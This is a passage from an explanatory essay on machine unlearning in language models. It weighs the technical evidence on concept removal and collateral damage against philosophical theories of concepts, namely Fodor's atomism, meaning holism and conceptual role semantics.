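# Whether a single concept can be removed from a model without removing its inferential neighbors

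## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training on an enormous body of writing gives it a great deal of knowledge, including some that its developers would rather it didn't contain, from private details about individuals to information that could help someone make a weapon. Machine unlearning research tries to remove such knowledge and leave the rest intact. The field began with privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection rules, and researchers have since applied it to safety.

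Unlearning is harder to use for safety than for privacy. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge privacy the most viable application, because a request to delete someone's data points to particular records. Dangerous knowledge doesn't correspond to particular records. Much of it overlaps with ordinary science, and a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge it still has. This raises the question of whether a developer can remove a single concept without also removing its inferential neighbors, the concepts and facts that support it or follow from it. The answer depends partly on how networks store information and partly on what a concept is, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

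### Concepts, facts and capabilities

A developer who wants to remove chess from a model might be targeting a fact, such as Bobby Fischer becoming world champion in 1972, or a capability, such as playing a legal game from start to finish. The target might also be the concept CHESS (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals), meaning whatever the model uses to think about chess at all. These targets are different. Many people have CHESS but have never heard of Fischer, many others know what chess is but can't play it, and a simple chess program plays well while having, on most accounts, no concept of anything.

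Concepts and capabilities are harder to separate than the example suggests. According to the encyclopedia survey *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023), concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, and most cognitive scientists take them to be mental representations. But some philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, so having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On that view, removing CHESS does remove a capability, but one much broader than playing chess.

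Real requests are also unclear about what to remove. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. The scope is unclear even for a single fact. If a model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to make a policy decision about whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

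One approach is to define a concept as a collection of facts. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), and define the concept as every such triplet that includes the target. After Harry Potter is removed, the model should not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, or "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that the definition excludes knowledge of how to do something. The definition is workable, but it oddly implies that even a perfect removal deletes some knowledge of each neighbor, because the fact that Harry Potter defeated Voldemort is also a fact about Voldemort.

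### How a model holds knowledge, and how developers change it

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Much research suggests that facts are stored mainly in one part of the network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the first half of such a layer responds to a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A filter then lets only strong responses through, and the second half adds information associated with the bridge. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces the evidence back to experiments in which researchers located facts in these layers and altered them. However, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that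 nobody knows how to find one self-contained piece of information in the weights and cleanly delete it.

Developers can intervene before training or after it. Data filtering comes before: the developer leaves text on some subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns from it. Unlearning changes a model that already exists, usually by training it further toward a new goal. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write that goal as a quantity for the training procedure to make as small as possible:

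$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

Here $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at what it should forget, $L_r$ falls as it gets better at what it should keep, and $\Omega$ grows as the weights move away from their original values. The other symbols set how much each term counts. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so minimizing it makes the unwanted text less probable. The formula has no separate term for neighbors, so a neighbor is directly protected only if it is among the examples used to compute $L_r$.

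Knowledge editing, like unlearning, changes a trained model, but it aims to replace an old answer with a new one rather than just remove it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. A good edit should hold when the question is reworded and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

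### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers use a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In the classical version of the problem, the forget set is part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. Removal is then judged against a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Training involves chance, since the initial weights and the order of the examples vary, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the distributions are identical. A common approximate version asks that, for every set $S$ of possible models,

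$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta,$$

and that the same hold with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, hardly anything about a model reveals which of the two procedures produced it.

This standard is appealing because text the model never saw cannot have shaped its weights. It also avoids asking too much of an unlearning method, since a retrained model will often get some of the "forgotten" questions right by generalizing from the remaining text. A method that pushes the score to zero has therefore removed too much. The usual objection is that retraining a large model is often too expensive, which is why people want unlearning in the first place.

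Removing particular examples from a model's training data may not remove the concept behind them. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to forget two circles and a star from a collection of shapes. A model retrained without those three shapes still recognizes the circles because it was trained on many others, but fails on the star because it was trained on few others. The researchers propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole concept. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without any examples of the concept.

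The retraining standard does not determine where a concept stops and its neighbors begin, so the developer has to draw that boundary before applying it. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Leaving only the copyrighted pictures out of the training data may miss photos of people in Halloween costumes. Leaving out everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colors red and blue might well remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to list every example of a concept, and that some general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, may not correspond to any particular part of the training data.

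The standard also doesn't guarantee that neighbors survive. Some training examples help a model with other examples too, an effect that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss as "cross-influence". Where this effect is strong, a model retrained without the forget set is also worse on the neighbors, and an unlearned model that matched it would be equally worse. Some apparent collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that should have stayed, is therefore what perfect unlearning would produce.

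### Removal and suppression

A model can also stop expressing knowledge that it still has. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely or blocks them. Suppression can be as simple as a filter between the model and its user. Much of what is called unlearning in language models is suppression. *SoK* (2025), another survey, explains that this is because true removal often requires modifying all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model.

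*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that a model's failure to express a concept is weak evidence that the concept has been removed. The paper divides a model into a backbone, which computes internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can remove nearly all information about a concept from the model's output, but it cannot reduce the information in the representations, which depends only on the backbone. Methods that change the backbone could remove more, but only a test of the model's internals would show whether they had.

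Most tests examine a model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues object that benchmarks typically count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the reference answer, so a model trained to reply "I don't know" scores very well. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the target data. By that definition, WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, measures the suppression of a capability rather than unlearning. Their point is sound, but most experiments use the word more loosely, for any change after which a trained model no longer has, or no longer shows, the knowledge in question. That usage will probably persist.

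The same doubt applies to neighboring concepts, though it gets less attention there. If a model stops answering questions about vaccines after a developer applies unlearning to a related concept, it may have lost its knowledge of vaccines, or it may only have started refusing the questions.

### Three ways for a neighbor to depend on a concept

Removing one thing can take another with it for quite different reasons. FATHER and MOTHER will do as an example.

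The dependence may be constitutive, meaning that having one concept is part of having the other. The standard example is BACHELOR, which on the classical theory consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, so nobody could have it without having UNMARRIED. FATHER and MOTHER are less clear-cut. Perhaps grasping what a father is includes grasping that he is one of two kinds of parent, the other being a mother. If so, a mind that lost MOTHER would no longer have FATHER, only a concept with less content. One can reasonably doubt this, and measurements of a network alone would not settle it.

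Logical dependence holds between facts. Suppose a developer deletes from a model the fact that Carl is Ben's father, but leaves the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and that Carl is the father of all Ann's children. The deleted fact still follows from the other two. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats this as a weakness of most existing methods, which target facts in isolation and leave in place other facts that imply them. To prevent the inference, the developer also has to delete one of the two remaining facts, possibly the harmless one about Ben's mother. These deletions could leave the concepts FATHER and MOTHER intact.

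Two pieces of knowledge can also share storage, meaning that they use the same weights or internal representations. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2-7B. For each of twelve relations, such as who someone's father is, they picked out the 3,000 neurons (single units of the network) whose activity best distinguished questions about that relation from other questions. The sets for "father" and "mother" had 2,053 neurons in common. Two random sets of that size would share about eleven, because the researchers searched more than 835,000 neurons. Switching off the "father" neurons made the model less accurate about mothers.

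Liu and colleagues think the neurons for fathers and mothers may overlap because the questions about them concerned many of the same people. They also found that relations that share many neurons do not always interfere with each other, and that relations can interfere without being close in meaning. For example, switching off the neurons for a star's constellation made the model worse at identifying a landmark's continent.

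This report uses this three-way division to sort the evidence, and the field has no settled equivalent. The nearest precedent is in *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far the effects of unlearning spread from the target. The paper separates side effects that any clean removal would have to include, because the model could otherwise rebuild the removed concept, from incidental ones that reflect which topics happen to appear together in the training data.

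The division matters because some ties are harder to break than others. Shared storage depends on the particular network. Liu and colleagues found a different pattern of interference in the larger Llama-2-13B, though both models had the same training data. A logical tie matters in any model that can draw the inference. No engineering could break a constitutive tie, if any exist, because having one concept without the other would be impossible.

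An experiment can easily detect one kind of tie between concepts and miss the others. Switching off neurons reveals shared storage but doesn't test whether one fact follows from others. Asking a model to work out a deleted fact reveals logical dependence, even between facts that share no weights. The most common measurement, a drop in accuracy on neighboring questions, is compatible with all three kinds of tie.

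Philosophers of mind and language have long disagreed about how many of a concept's ties to other concepts are constitutive. Atomism is the view that a concept's content does not depend on its relations to other concepts. Holism is the view that it depends on its relations to all or most of them. Molecularism is the view that it depends on its relations to a few of them. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* illustrates molecularism with the example that "chase" means "try to catch".

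Experimenters have mostly avoided the question of what a concept is. Rinberg and colleagues observe that any work on erasing concepts raises this question, along with the question of how to measure the distance between two concepts, and say they "sidestep both". They treat a concept as a set of facts that a classifier groups together. This definition is sensible for building a benchmark, but the benchmark cannot detect constitutive dependence. If a model loses FATHER but still answers every question about MOTHER, it counts as having kept MOTHER, whereas a holist would say that removing FATHER changed MOTHER. An atomist would reply that the benchmark misses nothing, because any damage to neighboring concepts comes from logic or from storage, and better engineering could in principle prevent the damage from storage.

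## Atomism: each concept stands on its own

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind, gave atomism its best-known defense. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), he argues that having one concept almost never requires having another. The obvious exceptions are concepts built from other concepts, since nobody can have BROWN COW without BROWN. But Fodor thinks that most single-word concepts, such as HORSE, have no parts. If he is right, a mind could lose ANIMAL, RIDE and every other neighbor of HORSE and still have HORSE, or lose HORSE and keep all the rest.

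### How a concept gets its content

Fodor takes a concept to be a symbol in the mind, somewhat like a word in an inner language. He thinks a law of nature makes a symbol mean dog rather than cat. Under suitable conditions, which the theory still has to spell out, dogs cause the symbol to occur in people's minds, and they do so because they are dogs. The law covers possible dogs as well as actual ones, so in principle a person could have the concept DOG without ever encountering a dog. On his view, nothing else contributes to the symbol's content. Fodor calls the theory informational atomism because the symbol carries information about dogs roughly as smoke carries information about fire.

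Some mechanism has to connect dogs to the symbol, and most people rely largely on sight. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, could not, yet Fodor thinks she had the same concept DOG that he did. On his account, having the concept depends on responding reliably to dogs, by whatever means.

The theory also separates what is necessarily true of a thing from what someone must know to think about it. Two is necessarily a prime number, but many children have the concept TWO and lack PRIME. More controversially, Fodor holds that although bachelors are necessarily unmarried, it doesn't follow that a person needs UNMARRIED to have BACHELOR.

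Any theory of this kind has trouble explaining mistakes. On a dark night a cow may cause someone to think HORSE. If a concept means whatever causes it, then HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person hasn't made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave this "disjunction problem" its best-known form in 1984 and published his first attempt at a solution, asymmetric dependence, in 1987.

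The solution is to compare two causal links, from horses to HORSE and from cows to HORSE, by considering what would happen if either broke. If horses stopped causing HORSE thoughts, cows would stop too, because a cow triggers the thought only when it is mistaken for a horse. If cows stopped causing them, perhaps because the person had better light, horses would still cause them. The cow link depends on the horse link but not the reverse, so the concept means horse.

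Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, asks but does not settle whether this test assumes what it should explain. The natural explanation for why the cow link would fail along with the horse link is that thinking HORSE about a cow is an error, and errors depend on correct uses. But whether a use is correct depends on what the concept means, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning in terms of causes alone.

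### The case for atomism

People who disagree strongly about something can still be thinking about the same thing. The philosopher George Berkeley believed that chairs were mental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes Fodor asking whether anyone would therefore say that Berkeley lacked the concept MENTAL or the concept CHAIR. Presumably he had both concepts and held an unusual belief about chairs. If a concept's content depended on all the beliefs around it, people with different beliefs would never share a concept, which is Fodor's main objection to holism.

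The view that only a few beliefs matter needs a principled way to say which ones, and Fodor, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, thinks nobody has found one. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he proposes instead that having DOG is just being able to think about dogs as such, which requires no particular belief about dogs.

Another argument rests on how concepts combine. People can think endlessly many new thoughts because the content of a complex concept comes from the contents of its parts. Suppose a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous, but doesn't believe this of brown things or cows in general. The inference from BROWN COW to DANGEROUS is then part of the inferential role of BROWN COW, but it comes from neither BROWN nor COW. Typical examples don't combine properly either. A typical pet is a dog and a typical fish might be a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Properties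 do combine properly. PET contributes the property of being a pet, FISH contributes the property of being a fish, and a pet fish has both.

Jacob thinks this argument proves less than Fodor wants. If nobody can have BLUE without being able to recognize blue things, then nobody can have BLUE DOG without that ability either, but it doesn't follow that they must also be able to recognize blue dogs. Fodor's objection works only if the requirements for having the parts combine into the requirements for having the whole. His own theory would fail that standard too, because there are no blue dogs for anyone's brain to have locked onto.

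Fodor's third reason is that good definitions are rare. A definition would make a concept depend on certain neighbors, so he and several colleagues looked for signs of hidden definitions in how people understand sentences. If the mind stores "bachelor" as "unmarried adult male", then every sentence about bachelors contains a hidden negation and should be harder to understand. The researchers used sentences saying that if practically all the men in a room are bachelors, few of them have spouses. People found the version with "bachelors" easier than versions with "not married" or "unmarried". Other linguists have explained the result differently, and people may store a definition without consulting it every time they hear the word. Still, philosophers have looked for definitions for a very long time and found few.

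Fodor also has to explain why it seems so obvious that nobody could have BACHELOR without UNMARRIED. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that the only way to find out whether a man is a bachelor is to find out whether he is unmarried, and people mistake the lack of any other method for a connection in meaning. By contrast, people can recognize dogs by sight or by their bark without thinking about animals, so "dogs are animals" sounds less like a definition than "bachelors are unmarried".

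Jacob accepts the contrast but doubts that laws of nature link anything to bachelorhood. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe instantly became a widow, however far away she was, without any signal reaching her. Being a widow is a legal status, and so is being a bachelor. People usually infer who has such a status from other things they know. Jacob would therefore exempt legal concepts such as BACHELOR and days of the week such as TUESDAY from the theory, and allow them ties of meaning to other concepts. This seems a sensible retreat, since the theory would still cover concepts such as DOG and WATER.

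### A mind with only one belief

*Reference and Naturalism* describes atomism as the doctrine that a subject could have just one belief-content. Philosophers call such a mind "punctate", meaning that it consists of a single point. Holists think such a mind is impossible because a belief has content only if the same mind contains others, just as a person is a sibling only if they have a brother or sister.

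On Fodor's theory, a creature could think about horses even if its only thought were that there is a horse nearby. It would need no beliefs about animals, legs or riding, and it wouldn't have to be able to say what a horse is. It would be enough that horses reliably cause the thought and that any false alarms depend on that link in the way Fodor requires. A holist would say that the creature merely detects horses, as a smoke alarm detects smoke, because taking something to be a horse requires grasping some of what follows from its being one. Much of the disagreement between atomists and holists is about whether this creature is thinking about horses, and it is hard to see what experiment could decide that.

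The claim is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that evolution or engineering could produce such a creature. Fodor allows that God's thoughts might respond to dogs by a basic law, with no mechanism in between. Ordinary thinkers need mechanisms, and for some concepts the mechanism depends on other concepts. Democracies can't be recognized by sight, so anyone who can tell which countries are democracies has to reason from elections, courts and so on. An atomist can accept this and still maintain that ELECTION isn't part of the content of DEMOCRACY. So even if atomism is true, a real mind with DEMOCRACY would have many other concepts.

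### Taking COLOR out of RED

If concepts were definitions, it should be possible to subtract one from another. Subtracting UNMARRIED from UNMARRIED MAN leaves the concept MAN. But subtracting COLOR from RED should leave a concept of things that are just like red things except that they needn't be colored, and there doesn't seem to be any such concept. Linguists call this the residuum problem. The only thing one could add to COLOR to get RED is RED itself, and since whatever is red is already colored, COLOR would then add nothing to the definition.

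The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* explains that a square differs from other polygons in having four equal sides and equal angles, whereas what separates red from other colors seems to be only redness. Fodor finds the same pattern outside the senses, in DOG and ANIMAL and in CHAIR and FURNITURE. Nobody can say what to add to FURNITURE to get CHAIR. One might define red by pointing at a tomato and saying "similar in color to this", but pointing at a poodle doesn't define DOG. A poodle is similar to many things that aren't dogs, and the only similarity that would work is being a dog.

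Fodor uses the problem against the theory that concepts are definitions, since it shows that RED can imply COLOR without containing COLOR. This doesn't establish atomism by itself, because one could still hold that nobody has RED without accepting a basic rule of inference, called a meaning postulate, from RED to COLOR. Fodor objects that no one can distinguish such a rule from an ordinary firm belief. He imagines two minds that both infer that whales are mammals, one by a meaning postulate and the other from general knowledge, and asks how else they would differ.

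In *The Concept Concept* (2000), a review of Fodor's book, the psychologist Frank Keil and the philosopher Robert Wilson suspect that having the concept RED requires having the concept COLOR. They say they might hesitate to credit RED to an organism that could see only red things and couldn't think about other colors. An atomist would reply that this organism can think about red, even though it understands very little about it.

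A mind that had RED and lost COLOR would also lose RED if Keil and Wilson are right, but if Fodor is right, it would keep RED intact and only become unable to think that red is a color. It would not keep a version of RED with less content on either view.

Atomism is a problem for a developer who hopes to remove only part of a concept, for instance by keeping VIRUS minus whatever makes viruses dangerous. People can easily describe a subtraction that has no result. In *Semantic Arithmetic*, Yablo discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's question about what remains of raising one's arm after subtracting the arm's going up. Yablo suggests that Wittgenstein was really asking why we feel sure, before we have looked, that something must remain. A developer can try to remove particular beliefs about viruses, but that changes what the model believes and leaves its concept of a virus as it was.

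### What atomism lets a developer remove

In principle, then, a developer could remove any concept that has no parts without affecting other concepts that have no parts. Complex concepts depend on their parts. WATER and H2O refer to the same substance, and Fodor gives them the same content, but he counts them as different concepts because H2O has HYDROGEN as a part. A model that lost HYDROGEN would lose H2O but could keep WATER.

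Most of what developers want to remove, however, such as dangerous knowledge, consists of beliefs and skills rather than concepts in Fodor's sense, and atomism is a theory only of concepts. Losing HORSE would destroy every belief that contains it, including the belief that horses are mammals, but MAMMAL would survive. Someone who forgets nearly every fact about horses, though, still has HORSE as long as horses reliably cause the right thoughts. So an unlearning method could delete many facts about a subject without removing the concept. In Fodor's view, anyone who defines a concept as a set of facts, as Yamashita and colleagues do, has confused the concept with what people believe about it.

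Fodor was also a holist about evidence. He accepted Quine's argument that no observation tests a belief in isolation, since a person can always keep the belief by revising others. He concluded that in principle any belief may bear on any other. An atomist can therefore hold that concepts are independent of one another and still agree that a model may rebuild a deleted fact from the facts that remain.

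Beliefs also help keep a concept connected to the world. People recognize dogs partly because they know what dogs look like and that they bark. Whatever maintains the link between a concept and its object is a sustaining mechanism. Fodor's open-ended list of these mechanisms includes eyesight, a bell that rings when the dog shakes its head, gossip, experts, written records, telescopes and scientific theory. Archaeologists can think about the dogs of ancient Sumer because of tooth marks on old bones, but only if they know enough to interpret them.

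According to Fodor, none of these mechanisms contributes to a concept's content. Jacob illustrates this with people who can't tell an elm from a beech but can ask a botanist. The botanist serves as an instrument, much like a telescope, which helps people's thoughts about stars track the stars but isn't part of what "star" means.

Fodor regards the workings of these mechanisms as a question of engineering, not metaphysics, but developers care about the engineering. Suppose a person can detect viruses only through a theory of infection. If the person loses the theory, nothing connects VIRUS to viruses any more, and on Fodor's own account a symbol with no lawful link to viruses doesn't mean virus. The person therefore loses the concept, just as they would if the theory had been part of its content. The difference is that another way of detecting viruses, such as asking a doctor, could have prevented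 the loss.

Whether a neighboring concept survives therefore seems to depend on how many routes connect it to what it refers to. DOG has dozens and should survive the loss of almost any one of them. BACHELOR has only one, so in practice it would probably disappear along with UNMARRIED, whether or not the tie between them is constitutive. Scientific concepts probably vary a great deal. Protons are invisible to the naked eye, for example, but physicists can detect them in several ways.

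Atomism may also not apply at all to some scientific concepts. Keil and Wilson point out that Fodor seems to make an exception for NATURAL KIND, the concept of a category that exists in nature, like gold or tigers. He suggests that nobody can have it without also having concepts such as HIDDEN MICROSTRUCTURE. If he is right, they observe, atomism is false of NATURAL KIND.

### Whether a text-trained model has such concepts

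All of this assumes that a language model has concepts of the kind Fodor describes. Some philosophers doubt this because of the grounding problem, which Grindrod (2026) summarizes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. In the first stage of training, a language model receives only text, so it has direct information only about how words are distributed. If content requires a lawful link to things in the world, such as horses, and the model has links only to words, then it has no concept HORSE for a developer to remove.

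Fodor's list of sustaining mechanisms suggests a reply, although he drew it up with people in mind. The list includes gossip and written records. Horses cause people to think and then write about horses, and that writing shapes the model's internal states. This causal chain is long, but Fodor sets no limit on length and only warns that testimony is less reliable than seeing for oneself. Many current models also learn from images, which shortens the chain considerably.

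The reply has a gap. Gossip lets people think about distant dogs because they already understand it, but the model's understanding is what is in dispute. Asymmetric dependence may make the problem worse. Suppose an internal state of the model responds to the word "horse" and, through what people write, to horses. The word would still trigger the state if horses no longer prompted anyone to write it, but horses couldn't trigger the state if the word didn't. The link to horses therefore depends on the link to the word but not vice versa, so by Fodor's test the state means the *word* "horse".

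A defender could answer that no particular word is essential. "Mare", "stallion", the French "cheval" or a good description might trigger the same state, and their common feature is that they are all about horses. This answer helps, but it isn't obviously enough, because the triggers are still all words, even if the list of them is open-ended.

Grindrod thinks that the way these models represent language counts against atomism, even though the features researchers have found inside them at first look like candidates for atoms. A model represents each word as a position in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. On this account, the distances between "horse" and every other word, including "pony" and "saddle", capture what "horse" means.

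## Holism: a concept is its place among the others

If the meaning of "horse" lies in its distances from other words, then atomism is false of language models and some form of holism is true. According to holists, HORSE would be a slightly different concept in a mind with no idea of a saddle, and removing one concept from a model also changes the concepts that remain. How bad that is depends on how large the changes are. Holists have also had to consider the size of such differences to explain how people with different beliefs understand each other.

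### Claims that people test together

The best-known argument for holism starts from evidence. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". Suppose a chemist predicts that a liquid will boil at 80 degrees, and it doesn't. The prediction rested on a theory, but also on assumptions about the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the air pressure, and on some arithmetic. The failure shows only that something in this collection is wrong, and the chemist can save the theory by giving up one of the other assumptions. Quine thought that people could keep any statement if they changed enough of the others, and that they might have reason to give up any statement, even a law of logic.

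He added that people usually disturb the system as little as possible. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street but finds an empty lot will stop believing the houses are there and revise a few related beliefs, but will not change their beliefs about physics.

So far this is confirmation holism, a claim about evidence, which Fodor accepted. A claim about meaning needs another premise. Block finds one in logical positivism, an early twentieth-century movement whose members identified a sentence's meaning with the method of confirming it. If a sentence means whatever would confirm it, and people can confirm it only along with a whole theory, then it has no meaning apart from that theory. The argument is valid, but few philosophers still accept the positivists' premise.

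### Concepts that people learn together

Block's second argument is about how students learn physics. In Newton's physics, force is mass times acceleration, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is what makes a thing hard for a force to accelerate. A student can't master FORCE first and then use it to define MASS, because explaining either concept requires the other. According to Block, nobody learns these terms from definitions in words they already understand, because no such definitions exist. Students learn the terms together while learning to solve problems. Block thinks circular dependence like this is common among the terms of scientific theories.

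This is probably the most persuasive case for holism, since it doesn't depend on positivism. An atomist can still object that how people acquire a concept is separate from what its content is. Fodor would count Newton's theory among the mechanisms that connect MASS to mass. The example also supports less than full holism, since it ties MASS to FORCE and MOMENTUM but not to SADDLE.

### Meaning as inferential role

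The third route identifies a concept's content with its inferential role, the set of inferences it takes part in. One motive is an old puzzle about names. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, so they would mean the same if meaning were only a link to an object. But a person can deny without contradiction that the Morning Star is the Evening Star. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore describe but reject the standard diagnosis that the two names have different roles in the language. For example, someone who has mastered "the Morning Star" will infer that the Morning Star rises in the morning.

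The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives VIXEN as a simple case. To have the concept is to be prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its recent form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defends a version in which the role is causal and lies entirely inside the head. Only some of a concept's causes and effects count toward its role. Block compares this with the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not the occasional amusement of penguins. For example, a mind could store FELIX IS A CAT and FELIX IS AN ANIMAL with an unknown symbol between them. If it tends to add the second belief when it comes to believe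 the first, and tends to conclude that Felix is not a cat when it learns that he is not an animal, then this role gives the symbol the meaning "if ... then", regardless of the symbol's shape.

In *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman insists that a concept's role includes its relations to things in the world, past and future. The philosopher Robert Brandom focuses on the inferences people should make rather than those they do make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains that people may change their minds about what follows from something's being gold, but what they *ought* to infer about its atomic number stays the same.

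If Block is right, training that changes what a model is disposed to infer also changes its concepts. If Brandom is right that the norms of a community of speakers fix content, the same training may leave the meanings of the model's words unchanged and only make the model worse at using them.

### From some inferences to all of them

This amounts to holism only if all of a concept's inferences help determine it, and perhaps only a few do. Block asks whether two people have different concepts if one infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and the other doesn't. What if they differed over inferring ANIMAL from TIGER?

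The traditional answer is that the step to ANIMAL is analytic, meaning that it holds purely because of what the words mean, whereas the step to DANGEROUS is synthetic and depends on facts about tigers. Quine argued that nobody can draw this distinction in a principled way. Fodor and Lepore set out the argument that holists then build:

1. At least some of an expression's inferential relations help make up its meaning.
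2. No principled line separates those relations from the rest.
3. So all of them help make up its meaning.

The connections soon reach the whole language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia".

Block is sympathetic to holism but calls this argument fallacious. There is no principled line between men who are bald and men who aren't, and a bald man can have some hair, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore also call the argument a slippery slope. This objection seems right. A blurred line may leave it unclear whether DANGEROUS is part of the concept TIGER, but it doesn't make every trivial belief about tigers part of that concept.

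Still, Block thinks the argument is partly right. Anyone who says that only some inferences count has to say which, and if Quine is right, they can't give the obvious answer, the analytic ones. The same difficulty threatens holists. If an inference can help make up a meaning only by being analytic, and no inference is analytic, then no inference helps make up any meaning, which is what atomists believe. Block denies that such an inference must be analytic. The kind of meaning he has in mind is in the head and is neither true nor false by itself, so it can't be true in virtue of meaning.

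Fodor and Lepore also raise Fodor's point about combination, that the farmer's inference from BROWN COW to DANGEROUS seems to come from neither part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block replies that the inference does belong to the parts, because the role of "brown" can include "dangerous if it's a cow". This makes the role of every word enormous, but holists already accept that, and ruling it out in advance would assume that holism is false.

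Refuting atomism and molecularism completely would show only that a change to one word alters what fixes the meaning of every other word. The meanings themselves could stay the same, since many patterns of use might fix the same meaning, much as many different vote counts can elect the same candidate. According to the encyclopedia, a holist who wants to conclude that the meanings change has to assume that every difference in use makes a difference in meaning.

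### The instability objection

If the stronger conclusion is true, learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo changes what a person means by "elephant", because they can now draw new inferences about elephants. That in turn changes the meaning of every other word they know. Fodor and Lepore list the consequences: no two people ever share a belief, nobody ever means the same thing twice, and nobody can change their mind.

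In Block's example, a person believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects the claim. Under holism, rejecting it changes what they infer from the sentence, and therefore what the sentence means, so the claim they now reject isn't the one they used to accept. Likewise, two people who seem to disagree are accepting and rejecting different claims. Holism also undermines reasoning, because reaching a new conclusion changes the meanings of the words in the premises.

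Holism would also cause trouble for psychology. A law that people who believe they are in danger release adrenaline depends on many people sharing that belief. Block replies that psychological laws need not mention particular contents. One such law might be that, whatever their goal, people try to do what they believe is necessary to achieve it. That rescues some laws, though apparently not the one about adrenaline, which he suggests was never a proper law.

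### Meanings that are similar enough

Harman and Block would replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On their view, two people's concepts of a cat are never identical, but they are similar enough for conversation. Block wants a "multidimensional gradient of similarity of meaning" and compares this change to the move from plain belief to degrees of belief. An author who believes each of the 100 claims in a book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, looks inconsistent if belief is all or nothing. With degrees of belief, the author's position makes sense, because a person who is 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent claims should be only about 37 percent sure that all of them are true.

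It is hard to say what makes two meanings similar. The natural answer, that both people believe cats are mammals and make good pets, fails on the strict view because people who don't share MAMMAL and PET can't share those beliefs. Similarity may also be scarcer than the reply assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Omaha, where a stranger's associations with the name may have very little in common with those of a person who grew up there. In his encyclopedia entry, Block concedes that nobody has made specific proposals about the dimensions of similarity.

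The philosopher David Lewis offered a reply that keeps sameness of meaning but makes it easier to achieve. A thing can satisfy a description of a role without fitting it perfectly, as long as it fits most of it. Block illustrates this with three inferences, $A$, $B$ and $C$, closely tied to the word "if". Instead of requiring all three, one can define "if" as whatever satisfies

$$(A \land B) \lor (A \land C) \lor (B \land C).$$

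Two people who disagree about $C$ can then mean exactly the same thing by "if", as long as both accept $A$ and $B$. However, a looser description may fit more than one thing.

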